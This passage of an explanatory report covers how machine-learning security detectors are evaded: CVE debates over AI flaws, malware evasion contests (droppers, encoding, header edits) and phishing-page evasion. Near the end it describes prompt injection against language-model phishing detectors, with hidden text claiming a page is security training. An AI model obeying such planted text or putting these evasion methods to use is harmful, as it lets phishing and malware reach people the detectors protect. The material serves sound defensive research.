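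Eleven days before the Proofpoint entry appeared, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took a different approach, publishing a note that treated misclassification as a vulnerability of an algorithm. The algorithm was neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, and the note named no vendor. Its formal claim was that for an input *x* with label *y*, an attacker can find an *x*′ within some arbitrary distance ε of *x* that gets a different label of the attacker's choice. If ε can be as small as one likes, this is too strong, because a typical network's output changes continuously, so an input well inside one class can change slightly and keep its label. In practice, though, attackers have usually found a small enough change. Nobody can patch an algorithm, and a customer cannot tell from such a note which products need attention.

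Two of the people who wrote the note had also written the Cylance note, and they were exploring the question more generally. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Spring argued that academic researchers knew about these flaws but had no clear way to reach the people who run the affected systems, and that identifiers might provide one. The Proofpoint case supports this. The talk and the code had been public for months before the company published its advisory, which opens with the CVE entry and gives customers two settings they can change.

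*Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related case for telling users as well as vendors about flaws. It also recommends that disclosures include a working attack, because machine-learning systems are often tailored to their users and it is hard to tell whether a particular system has a weakness without trying to exploit it. The drawback for a protective model is that criminals can use the attack too.

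NVIDIA makes the fullest case against CVE entries for AI models in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that an entry should track a discrete weakness that someone can fix. Any model open to unrestricted queries can be copied or fooled, so an entry for one would repeat what is true of all of them. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker submits database commands through a web form and the fault lies with the application that let them through, not with the database. It blames copying on unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, and says deliberately poisoned models may be an exception.

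By this argument, the Proofpoint entry could still be justified, because the exposed scores were a fault in one product and customers could remove them. Cylance is a harder case. NVIDIA would ask whether the model had failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem was specific to that model. For an image classifier, the answer to both is often no. But an antivirus model exists to enforce a security decision, and the bias that Skylight exploited was specific to Cylance's model and could be fixed. NVIDIA's reasoning is convincing when applied to the general fact that models can be fooled, but much less so when applied to a specific, repeatable bypass of a model used for defence.

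It can be hard to know when such a flaw is fixed. An ordinary entry lists the affected versions. For Proofpoint, the vendor listed every version as affected, although the entry covers the product "through 2019-09-08", which looks like the date of a repair. When a model is updated constantly, a version number may not be much help to a customer, and someone would have to repeat the attack to find out whether it still works.

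### How the catalogue and vendors handle reports now

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect that August, forbid deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses machine learning. But they advise against treating a detection bypass as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. A general promise to recognise new malware is hardly a claim about a specific pattern, so the Cylance bypass would probably not qualify today. A tester could still report leaked scores as a disclosure of information.

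The programme has not fully settled how to apply such rules to AI. In January 2025, its AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on the subject, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) mention two main concerns: bugs that arise when software loads a saved model, and prompt injection, in which text supplied by an attacker acts as instructions to a language model. The group thought most problems lay in applications rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

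Vendors have considerable influence here because many assign identifiers for their own products. OpenAI (2025), in a policy dated 20 November, excludes jailbreaks and other ways of getting round a model's rules, and asks people to report them through separate channels. It also generally reserves no identifier for problems on its own servers, so a weakness in a filter that the company hosts could fall outside the policy on both grounds. A vendor's refusal to assign an identifier is not necessarily final. If the problem has been publicly disclosed, the CVE Program's rules require a supervising organisation to decide whether it is a vulnerability. That organisation would still have to consider the advice on detection bypasses.

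Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that the CVE catalogue was not built for poisoning and evasion, and that the existing system for sharing vulnerabilities should connect with newer efforts to record risks to AI. One such connection opened in 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws that can pass reports to the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Specialists there review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and vendors. This gives testers a way to report a weakness in a model even if the weakness never receives a CVE number.

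Much of the CVE Program's other recent work on AI concerns the growing number of ordinary software bugs that AI systems find. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July on the resulting workload. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes letting AI companies assign identifiers to bugs they discover in other people's products, subject to human validation. Neither the forum nor the pilot changes the position of someone who has found a way past a spam filter.

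## Malware evasion competitions, 2019 to 2021: attackers and defenders under common rules

Skylight and Silent Break Security each chose their own target and measure of success, so their results are hard to compare. In August 2019 three security companies opened a public contest in which everyone attacked the same malware detectors with the same malicious programs. Endgame supplied the detectors. MRG Effitas, a firm that tests antivirus products, built the submission site, and VMRay provided the sandbox, an isolated system for running malware safely. The contest returned in 2020 and 2021 with an extra track for building detectors. The organisers later added tracks for phishing pages and face recognition.

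### Fifty malicious programs and three open models

Elastic now publishes Endgame's announcement, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, because the two companies merged in October 2019. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and white-box access to three models, including their code and parameters. They had to alter the programs so that the models classified them as harmless, while keeping the programs working. An altered program earned one point for each model it evaded, for a maximum score of 150.

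One model was the EMBER classifier, which Deep Instinct had also used to prepare its attacks. It comes from a dataset that Endgame released in 2018. According to Košťál and Jureček, the original release covered 1.1 million files, with features such as a file's size, the functions it imports and statistics about its text. The classifier is a large set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about these features. During training, each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

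The other two models were MalConv neural networks, which read a file's raw bytes instead of extracted features. One of them had no negative weights, so a sequence of bytes could count as evidence that a file was malicious but never that it was harmless.

All three models were easier targets than a commercial product, with no lists of known good or bad files to check against. The organisers had set the thresholds so that every model caught all 50 original programs, which meant that any later miss had to be due to the alteration. At those thresholds, EMBER flagged fewer than five in a thousand harmless files, but both neural networks flagged more than half, far too many for a commercial product.

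About 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one model, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, on 28 August, and another contestant did so a few hours later. Contestants mostly added data to the end of a file, inserted sections copied from harmless programs, or packed the malware, which means compressing or encrypting it inside another program that unpacks it when run.

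MRG Effitas found that adding data to the end of a file rarely fooled conventional signature scanners. Packing was still the most common way past signatures, but many machine-learning engines treated packing itself as suspicious, and some flagged even a packed copy of the Windows calculator. Like Skylight, the company recommended combining models with other kinds of detection, but it thought this would probably cause more false alarms.

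### Checking that the malware still works

For the validity check, the sandbox ran each altered program and compared its indicators of compromise (traces such as the files a program writes or the servers it contacts) with those of the original. The check was necessary because common edits broke some of the malware. Adding sections made certain files useless, and packing worked on only some files.

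However, the check was unreliable for much of the three-week contest. MRG Effitas reports that the system marked valid samples as invalid and invalid ones as valid. Some contestants thought they had reached the maximum score and discovered days later that they had not.

When a check rejects a working file, the attack looks weaker than it is, and the attacker may waste time repairing something that works. Accepting a broken file makes the attack look stronger than it is. It is also unfair to count that file as a miss by the detector, since a program that only crashes may be harmless.

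Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because malware can behave differently from one run to the next. For 2020 the organisers selected programs that left consistent traces in the sandbox. This made the check more reliable but excluded malware with less predictable behaviour.

### The 2020 rules

Microsoft (2020) announced the next edition with CUJO AI, a network security company. The defenders' track ran from 15 June to 23 July. Contestants could use any type of model, training data and features, but their detector had to meet three conditions:

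- a false positive rate of no more than 1%
- a detection rate of at least 90% on ordinary malware
- an answer within five seconds for any file

The time limit left little room for running a suspicious file before judging it.

The attackers' track ran from 6 August to 18 September and used 50 new malicious programs and three models. Attackers saw only whether a model judged a file malicious or harmless, not the score it gave the file. Altered files had to stay under 2 MB and leave the same traces in the sandbox as the originals. Each successful evasion again earned one point, and ties went to the contestant who had made fewer queries to the models. Winners had to publish their methods. The first prize in each track was $2,500 in credit for Microsoft's cloud service.

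The organisers gave all contestants a copy of one target, an EMBER model, but those who had entered the defenders' track also knew the inner workings of a second target.

### PEberus, the winning defence

Only two contestants submitted a valid defence. Erwin Quiring, Konrad Rieck and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig won with PEberus, which combined several defences, each suited to a different kind of attack. They describe it in *Against All Odds* (2020).

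The defence used several models trained on different features. Changing a file's imported functions may fool a model that relies on them but not one that relies on other features, so the attacker has to find a change that fools every model. However, false positives can add up. If any of four models can flag a file on its own, and each wrongly flags a different 0.5% of harmless files, the combination wrongly flags 2%, twice what the contest allowed.

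One of the models was monotonic, meaning that adding content to a file could never lower its score. Formally, if every feature value in *x*′ is at least as large as the corresponding value in *x*, then *h*(*x*′) ≥ *h*(*x*), where *h* is the model's score. In a model that adds up weights, this means that no weight is negative. Such a model would have withstood Skylight's bypass of Cylance. But it can't use signs of harmlessness to clear a legitimate program that has some suspicious features, so it tends to produce more false positives. It also gives no protection against an attacker who removes or hides evidence of malice.

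PEberus also checked for content in unused parts of a file, which Cylance's feature extraction had treated like any other part. Mosquera (2021), in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, credits the Braunschweig team with checks for duplicated sections, extra bytes between sections and extra bytes after the end of the program. All three features are more common in altered malware than in ordinary software.

The last part monitored sequences of queries. An attacker who sees only verdicts often submits many slightly different versions of one file. Each may look unremarkable alone, but a defence that compares each file with earlier ones can detect the resemblance and treat the whole series as an attack. This works best against attackers who experiment on the live system, because those who do most of their work on a private copy submit far fewer files.

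### How the 2020 attackers got through

Contestants got past PEberus 65 times (a 23% evasion rate), the other contestant's model 165 times (58%) and the organisers' EMBER model 270 times (94%). These figures imply roughly 285 valid attacks on each model, so PEberus stopped about 220.

That other model came from SECRET, a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, which also won the attackers' track. SECRET (2020) explains how the team's members, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, beat all three models. They placed each malicious program inside a new, harmless-looking program, called a dropper, that released it when run. To get past their own model, they made the dropper resemble legitimate software by importing functions it never used.

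PEberus, whose design Ceschin and Botacin did not know, accepted some of these droppers and blocked others. All the droppers shared the same code, so the two researchers inferred that the model was detecting parts of the malware inside. They encoded the malware, which got most of the blocked files past PEberus, and a different encoding got the rest through.

A monotonic model could not be expected to stop the encoded malware, because encoding hid evidence instead of adding harmless content. Checks for unused content probably had less to find too, because the dropper used the encoded data when it ran. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes two general weaknesses behind these results. Unused imports fool models based on the frequency of words such as function names, and encoding fools models that read raw bytes.

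SECRET evaded PEberus with all 50 programs, so it must account for at least 50 of the 65 successes, and all the other teams together for no more than 15. Without SECRET, PEberus would have looked much stronger. SECRET must also account for at least 50 of the 165 successes against its own model, which it attacked with inside knowledge. The ranking of the defences therefore depended a good deal on who was attacking them.

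About 60 people registered in 2020 and only five got past at least one model with working malware, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The organisers first declared Ryan Reeves the winner because he had overtaken SECRET in the last hours by using fewer queries. While reading his write-up, one of them realised that for the last five days the system had accepted every file as valid, even those that crashed. A fix for a small bug had caused the error. The organisers corrected the results and SECRET won. Submitting a broken file after each change to the system would have revealed the problem immediately.

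CUJO AI also uploaded ten of the original programs to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of the engines detected them. The rate fell to 62% for SECRET's versions, which had taken weeks of work against the three contest models, and to 53% when the organisers put the originals into self-extracting archives with a common compression tool. The ordinary archives were therefore somewhat more effective than SECRET's files at evading commercial engines, at least as VirusTotal runs those engines.

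### Six defences in 2021

The 2021 organisers banned self-extracting archives and droppers that save the original malware to disk, because a real antivirus product would scan the malware once it was saved. They also chose a wider range of Windows file types, which made attacks harder to automate. SECRET responded by releasing the malware in memory. This broke programs that start a second copy of themselves from disk, because the file on disk was now a harmless one.

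Contestants now faced six defences, and for the first time nobody achieved a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the leading contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 programs past every model. SECRET won again, with 196 evasions out of a possible 300.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Models to evade | 3 | 3 | 6 |
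| Attacker's access | white-box | verdicts only, except for known models | black-box, except for a contestant's own model |
| Registered contestants | about 70 | about 60 | more than 120, including the phishing track |
| Best malware score | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 196 of 300 |

CUJO AI also reports almost 90,000 malware submissions and says that attackers evaded the best defences less than 0.2% of the time. The rate is this low largely because one contestant searched inefficiently. In the provisional results that SECRET (2021) published, that contestant made 55,701 of roughly 87,000 queries and achieved 114 evasions, while SECRET achieved 196 with only 600 queries.

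The total probably also counts each file once for every model that judged it, because CUJO AI describes SECRET's 600 queries as spread over six models. If so, each defence judged only about 15,000 files, and the best one was evaded 162 times, a rate of about 1%. SECRET gives 4.18% for the same 162 evasions, but that is their share of all 3,874 evasions in the contest, not an evasion rate.

The best defence was SECRET's own. SECRET had tuned it to detect as much malware as possible, and it met the organisers' limit of 1% false positives. But when they tried it on other collections of harmless software, it flagged almost everything except files from a clean installation of Windows. They remarked that "sometimes overfitting is rewarded". The organisers' rule was right, but they had enforced it with too narrow a set of harmless files. SECRET had complained about this the year before, and now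 suggested letting contestants submit harmless files as well, to try to trigger false alarms.

The runner-up was Alejandro Mosquera, whose defence allowed 193 evasions. He assumed that attackers would eventually get past any model and tried to slow them down with several layers. One layer stored fingerprints of malware it had already detected, based on the parts hardest to alter without breaking the program. Another chose randomly among neural networks, so an attacker could not rely on getting the same result twice.

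Mosquera also came second as an attacker. He found that EMBER's features include some header fields that Windows ignores, which an attacker can change freely. This weakness also applies to models trained on SOREL, a larger dataset that uses the same features. He had no sandbox of his own and spent many of his 3,004 queries on files he could not test first, whereas SECRET tested its files privately before submitting them.

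### What a contest can and cannot measure

In a laboratory benchmark, researchers usually choose the attacks in advance and run them automatically. The contest gave independent attackers several weeks, an incentive to win, and the chance to change their approach after every failure. PEberus had protections against added content and repeated queries, so SECRET used encoding and did most of its testing elsewhere. A fixed set of attacks might not have included that combination. The contest also recorded how many queries each attacker needed, which is a rough indication of effort.

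Nobody can repeat a competition's result exactly, because it depends on who enters and how much time they have. SECRET acknowledged this limitation when it questioned how representative its second place in the 2020 defenders' track was. A defence that survives a contest with five successful attackers may still fail against another attacker.

The contest also lacked many of the protections a real company has. The models classified files without running them, so behavioural detection could not catch malware as a dropper released it. There were also no analysts to investigate suspicious activity, and sending 55,701 altered files to a real service could well attract attention. The attackers took no legal risk, because the organisers had invited them to attack these models. Mosquera states that he attacked no commercial security software. Attacking a company's live system without permission can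 be a crime, which is a reason for ethical hackers to get written authorisation and may make some attackers more cautious.

In other ways the contest made evasion harder than it is for a criminal. Elastic notes that real attackers more often change a program's source code or how they compile it, which gives them more freedom than editing a finished file. A criminal may also need only one working file and one vulnerable target, while contestants were assigned 50 programs to get past six detectors.

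### Retraining on altered malware

Adversarial training can go wrong, as the SECRET team found while preparing for the 2021 contest. It trained versions of its model on about a million EMBER samples, with and without altered malware from earlier contests. The model trained on EMBER alone missed most of the altered files, but adding 594 files from the 2019 contest produced a very high false positive rate.

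One likely reason is that the 2019 files were all variants of the same 50 programs, and many of them contained material copied from harmless software. If this material appears repeatedly in training files labelled malicious, a model may learn to treat it as a sign of malware.

Adding only the 50 files from 2020 worked much better. At the chosen threshold, the model missed 0.31% of the altered malware from both contests and flagged 2.57% of the files from a clean copy of Windows. The test included the 50 training files, but most of the altered malware came from 2019 and was new to the model. The model's success on these new files is good evidence that it learned something general about altered files, although this also led to false alarms on other software.

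Security vendors can generate altered malware in much larger quantities. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes a system that can produce millions of altered files, for example by adding large amounts of English text or clean code. The company uses them to test and retrain its own detector. CrowdStrike says the altered files are executable programs, unlike the output of methods that change only the numbers a model receives.

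CrowdStrike reports a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels" when it trains on new altered files. This seems to mean that more malware keeps a confidently malicious score after alteration, not that the product detects 19% more malware or that evasion falls by 19%. CrowdStrike does not give the starting level, so readers can't work out how many altered files still get through.

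In a separate experiment, on data selected to resemble real malware, the detection rate rose from 80% to 90% as CrowdStrike added more altered files to the training set, which would halve the number of missed files. The false positive rate stayed the same, but CrowdStrike does not state it. Both results are the vendor's own and come from an article that promotes its product. They make it plausible that retraining helps, but do not show how the detector would fare against someone like SECRET, who would look for a method that the system does not generate.

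Researchers outside the large vendors now have more material for this kind of training, including nearly 78,000 altered Windows programs that Košťál and Jureček published in 2026, partly for this purpose. But AMG, a tool that generates such files, got past commercial engines more often when it chose its alterations at random (11.65% of the time) than when it used what it had learned from EMBER. Its training had apparently favoured alterations that worked poorly against other detectors. A detector retrained only on this kind of output could end up with equally narrow protection.

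### EMBER2024 and newer tests

EMBER was still in wide use long after its malware had gone out of date. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) count more than 600 citations of the original and present a replacement, made with the original's authors. The new dataset describes 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024, including Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs as well as Windows programs. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, so models are tested on newer files than those they were trained on.

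The most useful addition for testers is a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 engines on VirusTotal detected at first. The team rescanned candidate files at least 30 days later and included those that at least five unrelated engines now flagged as malicious. These are real files that got past the available defences, not products of an alteration tool, although the dataset does not show why each one succeeded. The method unavoidably labels a malicious file as harmless if no engine detects it on the second scan either.

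The new EMBER model detects 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues compare its performance on the test set and the challenge set using a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.9971 on the test set and fell to 0.5722 when they replaced the ordinary malware with the challenge files.

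Part of this drop occurs because malware is rarer in the second measurement. Malicious files make up half of the test set, but the challenge files make up only about 2% of the set used for the second measurement, so a larger share of the alarms would be false even if the files were no harder to detect. Another of the team's tests used 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the area was 0.8992. Rarity therefore cannot explain most of the drop. The challenge files are much harder to detect, so a model can look nearly perfect on recent malware and still do badly on the files that other products miss.

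The EMBER2024 test covers only the 12 weeks after training. *McNdroid* (2026), a dataset of Android malware spanning 12 years, lets researchers study how detectors decline over much longer periods.

Contests have continued. The 2025 Android contest that *DeepTrust* won also had a track for changes in software over time. Its organisers ran standard attacks themselves. In the track for altered feature values, the simulated attacker knew which features the detectors used, saw their scores and could make unlimited queries, which was far more access than the 2020 contestants had. *DeepTrust* passes each app through a fixed sequence of neural networks until one can decide. Its developers report that it beat the next-best entry by up to 266% under attacks on feature values and up to 217% on altered apps.

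Standard attacks make the entries much easier to compare than they were in 2020, when one team caused most of the damage to PEberus. They are also less demanding in one respect, because they could respond to a detector's scores but, unlike Ceschin and Botacin, could not work out why some files had failed and switch to a different method.

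## Phishing page detectors: what testers do compared with what criminals do

In August 2021 the evasion contest added a track for phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a bank, shop or email service to collect passwords. Contestants received the HTML code of ten such pages and had to alter it so that seven detectors classified the pages as legitimate, without changing how the pages looked to a victim.

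According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers expected most tricks to work on all ten pages or on none, so they set the difficulty by varying the detectors instead of the pages. The first detector received every measured feature unchanged. For each later detector, the organisers limited more of the features to a fixed range, so that contestants could not win by pushing one of those features to an extreme value.

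Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and an evasion counted only if this fell below 0.1, which is a hard target. The winning team, from Kaspersky, began by submitting harmless pages such as Wikipedia's, and four of the seven detectors scored even these well above 0.1. A product that blocked every page scoring above 0.1 would probably block many ordinary websites.

### Checking that a page looks the same

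The organisers opened each altered page in an automated version of Chrome, took a screenshot, and compared its hash with the hash of the original. A hash is a short code that changes if even one pixel does.

In some ways this check was stricter than a victim would be. Ryan Reeves, who finished third, had an early attempt rejected because his page rendered slightly differently, and one of Kaspersky's pages failed because it loaded too slowly. But the check only compared screenshots, which can't confirm that a login form still sends the password to the attacker.

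Even so, this constraint is much easier to meet than keeping malware working. A browser can rebuild a page from an encoded copy, so the code a detector reads may have almost nothing in common with the page the victim sees. A contestant can also compare two screenshots at home in seconds, whereas testing malware requires a sandbox that behaves like the organisers'.

Kaspersky entered a different team in each of the two tracks. The phishing team wrote a small script to compare hashes and got the maximum score. The malware team altered files that would have earned about 180 points, enough for second place, but some of them failed the contest's sandbox, so the team came sixth.

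### How the 2021 contestants won

Nine contestants took part, and four got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Kaspersky won because it used the fewest queries, 320, against 343, 608 and 9,982 for the other three. One complete submission took 70 queries, so Kaspersky used the equivalent of fewer than five submissions. The organisers' own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about the detectors. The last-placed contestant made 110,222 queries and scored three points. Query counts leave out the hours people spent thinking, so they are a poor measure of total effort.

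Kaspersky and Reeves both hid an encoded copy of the phishing page among harmless material and used a script to restore it in the browser. Reeves went through a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's home page, whose code passed every detector.

Kaspersky had no queries to spare for copying the detectors, so it ran small experiments. The detectors answered very quickly, so they were probably reading the raw code without rendering it. An almost empty page containing only the decoding script received fairly low phishing probabilities, which suggested that the script was not what triggered the detectors. The team then guessed that the detectors were reacting to an unusual mix of characters. Placing Bible passages between the encoded parts brought the probabilities below 0.1.

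### Retraining and its limits in 2022

The next year, the organisers trained some of the detectors on the structure a page has after the browser interprets its code. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), this stopped the earlier attacks.

*Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024), a field note on the 2022 contest, describes trying the 2021 approach on the ten new pages and eight new detectors. It earned 20 of 80 points. Two detectors still accepted every page, two more came fairly close to being fooled, and the other four resisted.

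The three researchers then found an approach that needed no script. They put the phishing page on top of a legitimate one, with a blank layer in between, so that a victim would see only the phishing page but a detector would also find plenty of legitimate content. Using a university library's website as the bottom layer, they got all ten phishing pages past four detectors. They also tried nine other websites beneath the first phishing page, and only Pinterest's content got it past all eight detectors.

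When the team used Pinterest for all ten pages, 67 of the 80 probabilities fell below 0.1 and none was above 0.13. But four pages failed the appearance check, and the team finished third with 46 points. The attack success rate across all page-detector pairs was therefore 58%, and would have been 84% without the check. The field note's text and table list different sets of four failed pages. Neither version adds up to exactly 46 points, so some points may have come from earlier submissions.

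*evasion phishing ai*, another contestant's notes, confirms that the screenshots still had to match exactly. The organisers no longer limited or counted queries, but they recorded 78,214 requests in the phishing track. The winner, Biagio Montaruli, did not make the most requests.

Gao and colleagues concluded that a detector retrained on the previous year's attacks is still vulnerable to fairly small changes in method, and their result supports this.

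### What criminals did to a commercial detector

Contestants know they are attacking a model and have weeks to study it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals behave similarly. Many research attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect a model's score.

A security company gave the team access to the records of a commercial detector that judges screenshots using several image classifiers, which look for things such as logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites, and it was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that looked as if someone might have altered them to fool the detector.

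The criminals used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped something on 20. Other pages left out the name or the logo. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that spammers and phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and they found no sign of gradient calculations.

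The sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. The researchers also selected pages by eye, and a person could miss the tiny pixel changes that some gradient attacks produce. They acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient attacks, because it is very hard to prove how an attacker made a page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that criminals use nothing else.

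About 4,500 of the pages did not look like attacks on the model. Many just differed from its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

### What researchers study instead

The same paper reviews all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% consider only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. That figure does not measure how many papers compute gradients or assume an unrealistic attacker.

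Only 20% of the papers ran experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention economics. Most (63%) studied images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. The count ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover any later changes in research.

### Should a test copy criminals or assume a stronger attacker?

Apruzzese and colleagues want testers to start with the attacker's costs and benefits. An attack is likely if it costs little and has a large payoff, and a likely attack that would do a lot of damage is a high risk. The system's owner then compares that risk with the cost of a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that academic researchers may study an all-knowing attacker, but think a company with a limited budget can reasonably deal with common threats first.

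The paper also reproduces a Twitter exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritise sophisticated attacks when so many ordinary ones already get through. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours, because the tools leave recognisable traces. Battista Biggio, a researcher, replied that such attacks find blind spots and force criminals to work harder, but he conceded that a complete product is more difficult to bypass than a single model. They were discussing malware, but the same disagreement applies to phishing.

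Two studies of the same research detectors show how much the choice of attack can matter. *SpacePhish Description and Resources* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) reports that changes that required little effort and almost no knowledge of the detectors caused small but statistically significant losses in performance. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) added 14 kinds of change, all designed to preserve a page's appearance and function. A program tried changes, kept those that lowered the detector's score, and completely evaded the detectors within 30 queries.

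Montaruli and colleagues also point out that the earlier low-effort changes had made some detectors rate pages as more malicious. A tester who tried only those changes would have greatly overestimated how well these detectors resist manipulation.

Against a real product, 30 queries may be hard to make. The program needed a score after every change, but to get any feedback from the commercial detector, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, open the phishing page, and wait to see whether it was blocked. Phishing campaigns are also short, with a median length of under 21 hours according to research cited in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026).

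An attacker can develop a trick before a campaign starts and then reuse it. If the trick takes *F* hours to develop and works on *n* pages, the development time is *F*/*n* hours per page. Such reuse is the best argument for testing against a stronger attacker, since one skilled person could supply many criminals. But it also gives defenders more copies of the same pattern to recognise, as Berlin argued, so *n* may stay small against a vendor that reacts quickly.

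The argument over gradients also overlooks the many attacks that don't use them, including those by Montaruli's program and Kaspersky's phishing team. Testers have good reason to imitate an attacker who experiments patiently without seeing inside the detector, even if criminals rarely do this now.

### Putting a price on the cheapest attack

Allagan and colleagues offer a measure that both sides could use. They took a public dataset of 11,055 websites from 2015, which rates each site as suspicious, neutral or legitimate on 30 features. A change that a phisher could make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up traffic, costs at least four. For a phishing page *x* that the detector catches, the minimal evasion cost (MEC) is

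MEC(*x*) = min *C*(*x* → *x*′), over every *x*′ that the detector accepts as legitimate,

where *C* is the total cost of the changes.

Four types of model were between 93% and 97% accurate on ordinary data. The median MEC was 2 for each, or roughly two days' work. In the attacks that took the least work, around 80% or more of the changes involved three features. Removing features helped only when it eliminated all the low-effort ways past the detector.

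The paper also proves that if a share α of the detected pages can get through after a single change at the lowest possible cost, then at least that share has an MEC no higher than that cost. The paper presents this as a limit on every type of model, but α depends on the model, so a better one could in principle make it smaller. The evidence for a common limit is that four quite different models gave the same median.

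These attacks changed feature values rather than pages. *CaFA* (2025) demonstrates the next step, using altered feature values as a guide for editing a real phishing page.

### Detectors that look at the page or use a language model

HTML tricks should matter less to a detector that looks at the rendered page. Phishpedia, a research detector, finds the logo in a screenshot and compares it with a list of known brands. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) tested it on 19,131 real phishing pages from 2024. It caught 35% of them, and 43% after the researchers added more brands to its list. They had not altered the pages, so the detector was missing most of what criminals were already putting online.

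The language model GPT-4.1, given each page's address, code and screenshot, caught 94% of the phishing pages. It wrongly flagged 7 of 243 legitimate websites and gave uncertain answers for another 54, while Phishpedia with the longer list wrongly flagged only 3. A company would have to decide how to handle the uncertain answers before using such a detector.

Removing the logo was one of the tricks from 2022, but a phishing page can now lack one by accident. *PhishGen* (2026) tested phishing pages written by language models and found that they reproduced a brand's text in 84.4% of cases but its logo in only 18.2%. Phishpedia detected 15.5% of the valid pages. The missing logos may also put off some victims, since participants in the study often mentioned a missing or broken logo when they judged how closely a page resembled the original.

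Detectors that use language models have a new weakness, prompt injection, because the attacker controls the text that the model reads. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, put instructions or false explanations in parts of a page that a victim would not see or notice. The most effective injections claimed that the page had a harmless purpose, such as security training.

They tested four language models on nine altered versions of each of 25 real phishing sites, or 225 pages per test. The models had recognised all 25 sites before alteration. They also developed a defence that marks the page's content as untrusted, looks up the brand's real web addresses and checks the format of the answer. The last column of the table shows how often the models, with this defence in place, wrongly flagged legitimate sites in a set of 250.

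| Model | Attack success, basic instructions | Attack success, detailed instructions | Attack success with the defence | False positive rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% | 25.2% |

Koide and colleagues counted every answer other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. A company could reduce these success rates by holding back any page for which the model gives no proper answer, but attackers could then take up its analysts' time with such pages.

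Similar attacks work on phishing emails, but the results vary widely. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) added a sentence describing the email as a training example. Llama Guard 3, a model built to moderate text, then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. General language models missed 0% to 28%, and a system called Jev missed none. But a forged verdict attributed to an earlier security check made Jev miss 24% of the emails it had previously caught.

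In both studies the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the results do not show that criminals use them, but they do reveal a problem with copying only known criminal tricks. Hiding a sentence in a page takes about as little effort as blurring a logo and requires no gradients, but it was not among the tricks found in 2022 because it would have been useless against an image classifier. A tester who prioritises low-effort attacks would include it as soon as the detector's owner starts using a language model.

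### What evidence would settle the dispute

None of these studies measures losses. To find out which kind of test predicts losses, researchers would need to run both kinds on several detectors before deployment, then record how many people gave their passwords to pages each detector let through and how much money they lost. These would have to include pages that the detector accepted with confidence, which Apruzzese and colleagues could not study. Victims' reports and later investigations could identify some of those pages.

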